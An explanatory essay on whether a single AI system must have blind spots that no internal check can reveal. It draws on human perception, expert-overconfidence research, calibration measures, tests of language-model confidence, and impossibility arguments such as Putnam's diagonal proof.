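# Whether a single AI system must have blind spots that it cannot detect internally

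## What the claim says and what would count as a blind spot

A blind spot in an AI system is a kind of input that the system gets wrong without any usable warning from its own checks. The term comes from the eye, which has no light-detecting cells where the optic nerve leaves the retina. This leaves a gap in each eye's field of view about 5.5 degrees wide and 7.5 degrees high. People rarely notice the gap because the brain fills it in from the surrounding image. Some writers claim that any single AI system must have similar gaps that nothing inside the system could ever reveal.

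People can trust what the brain fills in at the eye's blind spot more than what they actually see. Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017), in *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, showed 24 people pairs of striped patches and asked them to pick the one with unbroken stripes. In some pairs, one patch lay partly in the blind spot, where the brain would fill in any break. When both patches looked unbroken, the patch in plain view was the safer choice because only the other could contain an unseen break. The participants nevertheless favoured the patch in the blind spot by about 15%, and two further groups favoured it by 12.5% and 13.2%. Some of this is a general preference for the outer side of the visual field, because a smaller preference also appeared at nearby locations outside the blind spot. People are warier when they can see that something is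 missing, and *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* describes this for objects partly hidden behind others.

A person can nonetheless find the gap with one eye in under a minute. *Understanding human perception by human-made illusions* describes the usual procedure. The viewer marks an X on a page with a black disc to its right, closes the left eye, looks at the X with the right eye from about 40 centimetres, and moves their head slowly until the disc vanishes. Without help from the other eye or another person, the viewer relies on remembering the disc, being able to move, and assuming that the ink stays where it is. The test is easy, but the French scientist Edme Mariotte made the first documented observation of the blind spot only in the 1660s, which shows that a gap can go unnoticed for a very long time even when the people who have it are able to find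 it.

### The claim and its academic counterpart

The plainest statement of the AI version is in a blog post, *Why the singularity won't be singular* (9 September 2025). Its author opposes the idea of one all-purpose AI, on the ground that every system working alone must have blind spots and will be "incapable of detecting" them "internally". The author is "fairly certain" of this but concedes, "I cannot do the math". The author expects such a system to be sure of itself when it is wrong, and compares this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill in a field to overrate their ability.

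The post uses analogies instead of a proof. Radio astronomers combine dishes on different continents because the distance between them sharpens the image. A single disease can kill a forest of one species. An antenna built for one type of signal picks up no other type, however large it is. The telescopes and the forest suggest that diversity is useful, and the antenna suggests that every receiver misses something. None of them shows whether a system could discover that it was missing something, which is the part of the claim that needs the mathematics.

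Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, make a more careful version of the claim about language models, which are programs that produce text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. When a model fails because it doesn't know the answer, it tends to spread its probability over many candidates, and a simple statistic can measure that spread. But a model can also put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer, and then the statistic looks the same as it would for a right one. They write that a signal based only on the model's own distribution shows how confident the model is, "but not whether that confidence is warranted". They propose consulting a second model.

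This is hard to dispute for a statistic that measures only the spread of probability over one answer. Gorbett and Jana also claim more broadly that even well-calibrated models "cannot detect their own errors through introspection", because a model that is wrong has already committed to the wrong answer. That reason is too weak to support the conclusion. The person staring at the X has also committed to a wrong answer, an unbroken white page, but can correct it by moving their head slightly. A later computation by the same model might likewise correct an earlier one. A check could also read the internal states from which the model computes its answer, as well as the output distribution.

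### Where the system ends

Whether a system can detect an error "internally" depends on what counts as the system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no consistent distinction between AI models and AI systems. They propose that a model consists of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system also includes an interface to the world and whatever else the builders connect, such as a memory store or a database from which the model retrieves documents. A mixture-of-experts network, which sends each input through a few of its many sub-networks, counts as one model because its parts work together on a single answer.

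*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) makes much the same division in symbols, defining an agent at time *t* as the weights θₜ together with a scaffold Σₜ of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The weights alone keep nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to supply anything like the disc test, which requires a memory of what was there a moment ago. The scaffold also affects how well the agent performs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of SWE-agent, a coding agent whose designers gave a model purpose-built commands and feedback for editing and testing software, and concludes that the resulting score cannot be credited to the weights alone.

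An example from Gorbett and Jana shows how much a system's ability to detect its own errors depends on where its boundary is drawn. A model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, when the right year is 1941. If the system is only the weights and a single pass through them, it can check the answer only against the probabilities and internal states of that pass. If the model may also question itself, it might recall that the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 brought the country into the war, and notice the conflict. If the system includes a search engine, it can look the date up. If it has a memory that holds a user's correction from last week, it only has to retrieve that correction.

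The claim is nearly true by definition if "system" means a program that computes an answer and does nothing else, because such a program has no check to run. It loses most of its content if "system" extends to the outside world, since "internally" then excludes little. The dispute is worth having for a definition between these two, in which a single system is one trained model together with whatever procedures it runs on itself. This is narrower than the "AI system" of Sun and colleagues, which may contain several models.

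An internal check is a procedure that uses only the system's own inputs, weights and computation, with no new label, outcome or other model. A built-in calculator counts as internal because it works only on what the system already has. A web search does not count, and neither does a customer's complaint, which is an external label, meaning outside information about whether an answer was right. Products with search engines attached are therefore poor evidence on the question. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a low error rate in such a product may reflect good retrieval and tell us little about whether the model recognises its own limits.

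The term "blind spot" was already in use in machine learning. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, contrast "known unknowns", where a model errs with low confidence, with "unknown unknowns" or blind spots, where it errs with high confidence. In their example, an image classifier is trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Because colour separates the two groups perfectly, the classifier may rely on colour rather than noses and whiskers, and it then labels a white dog a cat with high confidence. Such errors cluster, as they do here on white dogs, so it makes sense to define a blind spot as a kind of input rather than an isolated error.

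Lakkaraju and colleagues hold that finding such errors takes an "oracle", a source of true labels. But they treat the classifier as a black box that outputs a label and a confidence score, and they assume from the start that the confidence score fails to reveal these errors. Their work leaves open whether some other check inside the classifier could have caught the white dogs.

### Calibration and discrimination

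Much of the argument about self-knowledge depends on distinguishing two easily confused properties of a confidence score, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

Take a model that answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it attaches a confidence of 70% to every answer, its calibration is perfect, because exactly 70% of the answers with that score are right. It also flags no error. The 30 wrong answers carry the same number as the 70 right ones, and a user who wants to find them has to check all 100. (Yona and colleagues make the point with a constant 60%.)

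A second model also gets 70 of 100 answers right, but it gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% confidence to the other 40, of which 16 are right. It is perfectly calibrated too, and its confidence score helps somewhat in finding errors, because 24 of the 30 are among the 40 low-confidence answers. The score doesn't distinguish the other six errors from the 54 right answers that also got 90%.

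The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model with the constant 70% scores 0.5, and the second model scores about 0.79. Yona and colleagues find that published values for real models on factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

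A model can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. If it attached 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, it would have an AUROC of 1, but its confidence would be far too high. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a milder form of this in open models of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families. For catching errors, poor calibration is a less serious fault than poor discrimination, because anyone with some labelled examples can rescale the confidence scores, but no rescaling can separate answers that share a score.

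A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on one kind of input. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that a multilingual model tested in Portuguese had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.045 over all inputs and 0.312 on those about dates and times. Small groups inflate this measure, which accounts for part of the difference. Still, a blind spot would look much like this from outside.

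Knowing an error rate is thus different from knowing which answers are wrong, for people as well as machines. An author whose earlier books all needed corrections has good reason to believe that her new book contains a mistake, even after checking every sentence, but she doesn't know where it is. Philosophers call this the preface paradox.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

The blog post runs together four claims:

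- Every learner errs somewhere.
- A given internal check misses some of a system's errors.
- Every possible internal check must miss some of them.
- A group of systems escapes the limit.

The least controversial part of the claim is that every learner errs somewhere. Yona and colleagues cite several proofs in this area, including arguments that no computable model can learn every function that might be the true one. But errors need not be hidden from the system that makes them. For example, a system that answered every chess question at random and marked each answer as a guess would be wrong about chess most of the time but have no blind spot there.

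The failure of one check is also only weak evidence about the others. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) distinguishes the information a system contains, the information it uses to decide which conclusions to keep, and the information available to its self-assessment. The self-assessment can miss an error that leaves a trace elsewhere in the system. Agolli cites an experiment by Orgad and colleagues in which a small classifier, trained on a model's internal states, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 when the model was asked whether its answer was true.

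That result shows that one model's self-assessment failed to use available information on one set of questions. It does not show that an internal check could find everything. The classifier needed labelled answers for its training, and classifiers of this kind transfer poorly from one dataset to another. Yona and colleagues take the poor transfer as a sign that the information is often missing from the internal states. They acknowledge the rival view that models do encode the truth and researchers have yet to find good ways of extracting it. The disagreement matters because no internal check can use information that the system does not have.

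The claim about every possible check is false if taken literally. A check that flags every answer misses no errors but is useless, which is why the definition of a blind spot requires a *usable* warning. For any particular error, there is also a check that flags only that input, but the system has no reason to choose it over the others. The version worth arguing about is that no check the system could choose without external labels will catch all its errors and leave enough correct answers unflagged to be useful.

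Claims about what nobody can find out are hard to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* (2006) explains that knowing something takes only one proof, while knowing that it can't be known takes a proof that no such proof exists. People often fail to imagine a proof just because they lack ingenuity. The philosopher Roy Sorensen uses "blindspot" in a strict sense, to mean a consistent proposition that a given person cannot know at a given time, according to an abstract on PhilArchive, an index of philosophical work. The eye's blind spot hardly meets that standard, since anyone could have found it with a pen before Mariotte did.

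The post recommends that AI systems learn to ask for help and to assemble teams with whatever expertise a problem needs. But a team is also a system, so a proof that every system has errors it cannot detect would apply to the team too, however many members it had. The advice can work only if the blind spots come from being a single system, and if the team's members err on different inputs or hold information that the others lack. Identical copies reading the same input would err on the same inputs and hold the same information.

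## The comparison with overconfident human experts

The comparison of AI systems with overconfident experts is an argument by analogy. Training in a narrow field makes people good at its problems, and success makes them confident. Their confidence then spreads to problems where their skill is untested, and they make mistakes there without doubting themselves. An AI system also learns from limited material, so on this view it should fail in the same way. The blog post that invokes the Dunning–Kruger effect relies on this reasoning.

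The analogy holds only if narrow training causes overconfidence in both human specialists and AI systems. Psychologists have studied the claim about specialists for decades, and their results only partly support it.

### Political forecasters

The best-known evidence on overconfident experts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. From the mid-1980s to 2003, he asked about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists to forecast world events. According to Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's lead essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) puts the total at about 28,000 predictions.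 WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000, probably because that figure counts each of the three probabilities separately.

The average expert in Philip Tetlock's study did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. When experts were 90% confident of an event, it happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. The experts did forecast far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

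Tetlock sorted the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. Hedgehogs were much more willing to call an event certain or impossible. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives their results on an accuracy scale where the experts as a whole score zero. Foxes scored 0.015, random guessing −0.01 and hedgehogs −0.025. Foxes also had better calibration and discrimination.

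Tetlock's categories measure a style of thinking rather than narrow training, so his hedgehogs match the experts in the analogy less closely than they first appear to. The economist John Kay quotes some of the questionnaire items, and a person counts as a hedgehog for agreeing, for instance, that people who can't make up their minds are annoying to listen to. Education and years of experience made no significant difference to accuracy. The comparison between fields fits the analogy even less well. The analogy predicts that experts will do well in their own fields and badly elsewhere. Foxes did forecast better in their own fields, but hedgehogs forecast worse in theirs than in fields they knew little about.

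Hedgehogs were also slow to learn from being wrong. Tetlock calculated how much each expert should have changed their mind after a surprising outcome, given the odds they had stated beforehand. According to Collins, foxes made about 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. Many experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. An external label therefore doesn't automatically correct an overconfident forecaster, who can explain it away.

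One of Tetlock's results does support the blog post's advice to work in teams. The hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' average forecast, and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. The hedgehogs held different big ideas, so their extreme errors partly cancelled out.

### The skill needed to judge an answer

Tetlock's study shows that experts can be overconfident but does little to explain why they fail to notice. Kruger and Dunning (1999) proposed a reason in *Unskilled and unaware of it*. In four studies, they tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how well they thought they had done. On average, students in the bottom quarter did better than 12% of participants but thought they had done better than 62%.

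The proposed reason is that judging an answer takes the same skill as producing it. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and won't notice the mistake, for the same reason. Kruger and Dunning call this a "dual burden". If it held for every kind of problem and every learner, it would come close to proving that a single AI system must have blind spots it can't detect internally, because a system that lacked the skill to solve a problem would also lack the skill to check its answer.

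Critics reply that simple statistics produce much of the pattern. Scientific American reports that on the 20-question logic test, the bottom quarter of students got 10 right on average and the top quarter got 17, while both groups guessed that they had got about 14. The bottom quarter's guesses were about four too high and the top quarter's about three too low. The same errors would appear if every student guessed 14 without any idea of how they had done.

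Part of this is regression to the mean. A test score reflects luck as well as ability, so the bottom quarter contains more than its share of people who had a bad day. If they estimate their score from their usual performance, they will overestimate it even if they know their own ability perfectly. People in the top quarter will underestimate their scores for the same reason.

The other part is that people in general rate themselves above average. Fortune (2023) reports that the bottom quarter thought they had beaten 62% of test-takers and the top quarter 68%. On average, the bottom quarter beat 12.5% and the top quarter 87.5%, so the bottom quarter guessed 49.5 points too high and the top quarter 19.5 points too low. If everyone had guessed 65%, the errors would have been similar, at 52.5 points too high and 22.5 too low. The figures could therefore arise even if the unskilled had no special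 blindness about themselves.

The objection doesn't explain some of the evidence for the dual burden. Students who were poor at grammar also graded other people's grammar less accurately, which self-flattery can't explain. Students who do badly in an exam are also worse at telling which of their answers are right, and this doesn't depend on their average guess.

Judging an answer often takes much less skill than finding it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents. That would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20, so the answer fails a check that any student can do. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard still gave a wrong answer, as did up to 90% at somewhat less selective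 ones. They had the means to detect the error but didn't use them. Similarly, few people can quickly think of a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but almost anyone can see that "sky" is right.

### Chess players and radiologists

The participants in those studies were students, but the analogy is about experts. In two experiments, highly trained people missed something within their own field.

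In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong chess players a position and asked them for the shortest win. The players could win in five moves with a smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces, or in three with a less familiar sequence. All of them quickly saw the smothered mate and said they were looking for something shorter. Their later review, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, reports that half the International Masters found the shorter win, compared with 18% of the Masters, one rank below, and none of the Candidate Masters, one rank below that.

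The experimenters then moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and every player who had missed the three-move win now found it. Seeing the familiar solution first had lowered the experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. With a gap that large, the stronger player almost never loses.

In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, the researchers tracked the eyes of a new group of Candidate Masters. These players also said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. They were sincere but wrong about what they were doing. This undermines self-checking more than a wrong answer would, because their search for a better solution was itself a check, and their first idea guided where they looked.

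The familiar solution blocked stronger players less, which runs against the idea that deeper specialisation brings deeper blind spots. It also mattered that the familiar solution won the game, because nothing about it looked wrong. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their eyes gradually moved away from it. Players can evidently reject a bad first idea but still miss a better move when their first idea is good.

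In the radiology experiment, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small lumps that may be a sign of cancer. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not see it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. A group of people with no medical training searched the same scans, and none of them saw the gorilla either. The radiologists' training therefore didn't cause the blindness, though it did little to prevent it.

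*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review that found five radiology papers on the subject, notes that other experiments used unexpected findings that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass. A radiologist could be excused for ignoring a gorilla in a lung because it has no medical importance. The review also notes that noticing one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice another, which resembles what happened to the chess players.

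The players could find the three-move win, and the gorilla was in plain view of the radiologists, but both groups had their attention elsewhere. A small change to the task or a different instruction could have fixed that. The experiments are good evidence that a sincere and skilled self-check can miss a large error, but no evidence that every possible self-check would.

### Experts who know their limits

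People in some professions know the limits of their knowledge much better than Tetlock's forecasters did. In their Cato Unbound essay, Gardner and Tetlock put weather forecasters among the best-calibrated professionals studied, alongside professional bridge players. Weather forecasters know that they become less accurate three or four days ahead and that beyond a week they might as well toss a coin. Gardner and Tetlock credit this to the forecasters' habit of making explicit predictions and revising them in response to clear and timely feedback.

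Kahneman and Klein turn this into a general account of when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and nurses, and they were surprised to find that they largely agreed. They concluded that the environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice in it with rapid, unambiguous feedback. An experienced fire commander's unease deserves attention because a burning building gives signs before it collapses. A trader's feeling about a share price deserves much less because the price already reflects any valid public information.

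On this account, Tetlock's experts failed because long-range political events are close to unpredictable, whatever a person's training. Their overconfidence is still a fault, since they could have said they didn't know. But it came from working in a field where people rarely get clear evidence that they are wrong, and a narrow specialist in a field with good feedback won't necessarily be overconfident.

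Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues to confirm it, without washing his hands in between, and so spread the disease he was predicting, which made his record look excellent to him. Kahneman had a different problem as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, assessing candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about each new candidate.

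Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning real skill at some parts of the job and little at others. Auditors may be good at judging a firm's accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Professionals and those watching them find it hard to tell where the skill stops. This is the best human evidence for the analogy, although the analogy places the limit of skill at the edge of a profession rather than inside it.

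Kahneman and Klein also distinguish two abilities that the analogy treats as one. Experts are often good at noticing that a case is strange, as when a physician realises that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease. They are much worse at telling which of their intuitions are sound, because a correct intuition and a faulty one feel the same. An expert may therefore get no warning that an intuition is faulty when the case looks ordinary.

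Some experts get around this by knowing which questions other people can answer better. Structural engineers tend to refuse questions that belong to chemical engineers, and weather forecasters know that colleagues elsewhere understand the local conditions better. Such experts can recognise the limits of their expertise from the type of question, without examining the quality of a particular judgment.

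### Tests on language models

Fractionated expertise applies fairly easily to language models, since a model may write excellent Python and poor COBOL. Narrow training applies less well, because large models are trained on text about almost everything. Several of the usual explanations of human overconfidence have no obvious counterpart in a machine. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) lists two of these, overly positive beliefs about oneself and the lack of an incentive to be accurate. Tetlock points to television producers, who prefer a guest with a confident story. So even if models show the same pattern as people, the cause may be different.

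*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* tested six models, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral 7B, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models gave a confidence level with each answer. They were most overconfident in languages where they did badly, typically rare ones such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and were well calibrated or even underconfident in Python and JavaScript. The weaker models were also more overconfident than the stronger ones.

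The statistical objection to Kruger and Dunning applies fully here. A model that states 85% confidence in every language, but gets 95% of Python questions and 60% of COBOL questions right, would be 10 points underconfident in Python and 25 points overconfident in COBOL. This shows only that its confidence doesn't vary. The paper accepts that the effect may be purely statistical.

Its main correlations have further problems. The experimenters also asked the models which of two questions they felt surer about, and turned many such choices into a score, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. They measured "overestimation" as stated confidence minus this score. But they had stretched the score to fit a scale from 0 to 1, so it shows which questions a model is surer of but not whether the model is too sure overall. This measure rises with accuracy (a correlation of 0.775), whereas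 a Dunning–Kruger effect would make it fall. The paper also prints identical correlations and p-values for the 37 languages and for the models, and six models are far too few to give a p-value of about two in a hundred million.

The same paper contains the most direct test of the analogy. It compares models trained further on one programming language with models trained further on eight, and reports a stronger effect in the more specialised models (0.921 against 0.831). Because this test uses the same measure, its result is only weak evidence on whether narrow training makes a model overconfident.

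In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the same yes-or-no reasoning questions to five models, all since superseded, and to ordinary members of the public recruited online. They generated questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The people got 66% right and thought they had got 70%, while the models overestimated their accuracy by between 20% (OpenAI's o1) and 60% (GPT-3.5).

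The models also stated similar levels of confidence, although their accuracy differed widely. A weak model that is as confident as a strong one will look like the bottom quarter of Kruger and Dunning's participants. The title of *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) suggests more generally that models may lack any self-knowledge specific to the individual model.

Within each model, lower confidence did go with lower accuracy. When GPT-4o or o1 lowered its stated confidence by 10 points, its accuracy fell by about 25 points, compared with about 5 for people. Sun, Li and colleagues call the steeper slope a stark case of the Dunning–Kruger effect, because the models became more overconfident as they became less sure. They suggest that a person may notice that a question is about a Roman emperor and remember knowing little Roman history, while a model has no similar cue about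 what its training left out. The experiment didn't test that explanation. The slope can also be read more favourably, since a small drop in these models' confidence was a strong sign of error. A user with some answers marked right or wrong could have learned to treat 90% confidence as a warning. Under Kruger and Dunning's explanation, one would expect confidence to be a weak sign of error, or no sign at all.

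*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* proposes a better test, which is to train models in different ways and see whether their skill at a task and their skill at judging their own performance always improve together. Developers can run this experiment on copies of a single model, but nobody can run it on people, because they can't restart their education from the same point.

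## Why some errors must escape a fixed set of internal checks

The claim that every possible check must miss some errors needs a proof, because experiments on human experts can't establish it. Writers on the subject use three arguments: some different inputs look identical to a system, a perfect self-check would make the system perfect, and anyone who knows how a program works can build a problem it fails on. All three are valid, but only the first comes close to proving that a blind spot exists.

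### Inputs that look identical to the system

Suppose a system must classify a signal lamp as red or green, and its only sensor is a greyscale camera. If the camera registers both colours as equally bright and the rest of the scene is the same, it produces the same picture for both. The system computes its answer from that picture, so it gives the same answer for both colours and is wrong about one of them.

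The same holds for anything else the system computes from the picture, such as a confidence score or a second opinion on its first answer. Write φ(x) for the representation of an input x. Every answer has the form g(φ(x)), and every check has the form h(φ(x)). If φ(red) = φ(green), then red and green get the same answer and the same check result, whatever g and h are. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that a system's honest self-reports must be the same for any two inputs it can't tell apart, so the reports can't indicate that the inputs differ.

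Since h can be any function, a cleverer check or more computing time won't help. A check that tosses coins won't help either, because it flags both lamps equally often. If half the lamps at that grey level are green and the system always says "red", every internal check has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on those inputs, so none can separate the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

The system can avoid overconfidence even though it can't avoid the errors. Suppose that during training someone tells it the true colour after each answer. It can learn that "red" is right only half the time at grey level 120 and attach 50% confidence to that answer. It still makes just as many errors and can't tell which answers are wrong. But the shade is no longer a blind spot, because 50% confidence on a two-way question is a usable warning, and the system could also decline to answer. The check counts as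 internal because it needs no new labels from outside after training.

This works only if the training data resembles later use. If 95 of every 100 lamps at that shade were red in training, the system learns to be 95% confident in "red". At a junction where half of them are green, it will still be 95% confident but right only half the time. If training included no green lamps of that brightness, the system has no basis for doubting "red". In these cases the merged inputs create a blind spot that the system cannot detect from any single picture. At most, an unusual number of pictures at grey level 120 might suggest that something has changed.

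Feedback can also be ambiguous. *A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (2016) considers two training examples with opposite labels that a learner can't reconcile. Either one of the labels is wrong, or the learner lacks a feature that would tell the examples apart. For example, if a system receives the labels "red" and then "green" for what appears to it as the same grey disc, the labeller may have been careless or the system may lack a colour sensor. The paper leaves the diagnosis to a human teacher and shows that the teacher needs few examples to expose the problem. Two are enough for a learner that copies the label of the most similar training example. Linear models that fit their training data whenever they can require at most two more examples than they have features.

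The proof applies only when two complete inputs lead to the same representation. If the red lamp always sits above the green one, the pictures differ and the system can tell the lamps apart by position. A red filter over the lens would also distinguish them, since it lets red light through and blocks most of the green. A system that can take another measurement may therefore be able to distinguish inputs that its last measurement could not.

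A neural network can also lose the difference between two inputs after the sensor has recorded it. The network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a new representation from the previous one. Training rewards correct labels, so it does little to preserve distinctions that the labels don't require. Researchers use the term "feature collapse" when inputs that differ in some important way get the same or nearly the same representation. For example, if the later layers keep only colour in the classifier that mistakes white dogs for cats, a confidence score computed from those layers will be as high for a white dog as for a white cat.

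Merging different inputs into the same internal state is often useful, since a classifier should treat two photographs of the same cat alike. It is also unavoidable in any system with limited memory. Ten bits can take only 1,024 values, so among 1,025 inputs at least two must share one. But the merged inputs may not need different answers. For example, a greyscale camera records some different colours as the same shade, but its images are adequate for reading number plates.

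Feature collapse, unlike the camera's loss of colour, leaves the distinction available elsewhere in the system. Internal checks, by definition, include those that read the pixels or the early layers, where the white dog and the white cat still differ. Only a distinction that never reaches the system is beyond every internal check. Networks also rarely merge representations exactly. If two representations differ even in the tenth decimal place, the proof doesn't apply. A difference that small may still be useless in practice, because a check needs some reason to treat it as meaningful.

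### Reversing the wrong answers

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and then runs a self-check that marks each answer right or wrong. If the check were always accurate, the system could reverse every answer marked wrong. Each reversed answer would be correct because there are only two options, so the system would get every question right. Therefore, a system that can't get every question right can't have a perfect self-check.

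Here "can't" has to cover every procedure the system could run, including the reversal. A system that gets some answers wrong may have an excellent check that it isn't using, like the students who said the ball cost 10 cents and didn't add up the prices. The argument therefore needs a separate proof that no available procedure answers every question correctly. The merged lamps example provides one. Alan Turing's halting problem provides another, because no program can correctly determine in every case whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

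The check's mistakes may be false alarms rather than missed errors. Reversing the flagged answers leaves the missed errors in place and turns each wrongly flagged right answer into an error, so the number of errors afterward equals misses plus false alarms. If no procedure can get fewer than 10 questions in 100 wrong, misses and false alarms must add up to at least 10, in any proportion.

Suppose a system gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a check flags all 30 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Reversing the 40 flagged answers would leave 10 errors, the fewest the limit allows. This system has no blind spot, because the check flagged every wrong answer. A different check might flag only 20 of the wrong answers and no right ones. Reversing those would also leave 10 errors, but these would be wrong answers that the check had missed. Both checks are consistent with the argument, so it can't prove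 that any error goes unflagged.

With more than two possible answers, knowing that one is wrong doesn't reveal the right one. The system could keep trying others until its check accepts one, but there may be too many to try. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves a version of the argument for images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. It considers a detector that either labels an image or rejects it as suspicious. Suppose the detector labels every original image correctly and never gives a wrong label to an image altered by ε or less, where ε measures the size of the change. It can then be the basis of a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2:

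1. Run the detector on the altered image, and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

The search must succeed because the original image is within range. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of the altered image, and therefore within ε of the original, so the detector's label is right. But the search could take impossibly long. A good detector might therefore exist for a problem on which nobody could build a practical classifier. Even under this result, then, a system might be able to recognise errors it can't correct.

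### Sequences built to defeat a predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, restates the argument for a predictor that sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and gives a probability for the next digit. Putnam required that a program be able to run a universal predictor, and that the predictor eventually learn every pattern a program could generate. He proved that no predictor can meet both conditions.

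For any computable predictor, the proof builds a sequence that the predictor fails to predict. A program runs the predictor to get its probabilities for the first digit, then picks a digit with a probability of 50% or less. It feeds that digit to the predictor, picks the next one in the same way, and continues forever. The sequence is computable because a program generates it, but the predictor never gives more than 50% to the digit that comes next.

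Laplace's rule, a simple predictor, estimates the probability that the next digit is 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of digits so far plus two. Suppose each new digit is the one the rule rates less likely, with ties going to 0. Before any digits appear, the probability of a 1 is 1/2, so the first digit is 0. The probability is then 1/3, so the next digit is 1. It is then 2/4, so a 0 follows, and then 2/5, so a 1 follows. The sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. This pattern is easy to spot, but Laplace's rule never detects it because it counts the digits and ignores their order.

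A better predictor would learn to alternate, but the same procedure would build a different sequence that it can't learn. Every computable predictor has such a sequence, but no computable sequence defeats every predictor, because the program that generates a sequence can also predict it perfectly.

Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed a method that seemed to avoid Putnam's result. It averages the predictions of many programs, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. An average over all computable predictors would learn every computable pattern, but no program can calculate it, because no program can list exactly those programs that always give an answer. Solomonoff and Levin therefore also included programs that may run forever without answering. A program can list this larger set, and Putnam's construction no longer works directly, because it might wait forever for an answer.

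The resulting mixture is "semi-computable". A program can estimate the probability the mixture assigns to any sequence, and its estimates only rise towards the true value, but nobody can tell how close they are.

Sterkenburg had already argued in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018) that this doesn't succeed. A prediction is the probability of the sequence with the next digit added, divided by the probability of the sequence so far. Estimates of both probabilities only rise, but their ratio can rise or fall, so the predictions may not be semi-computable even though the probabilities are.

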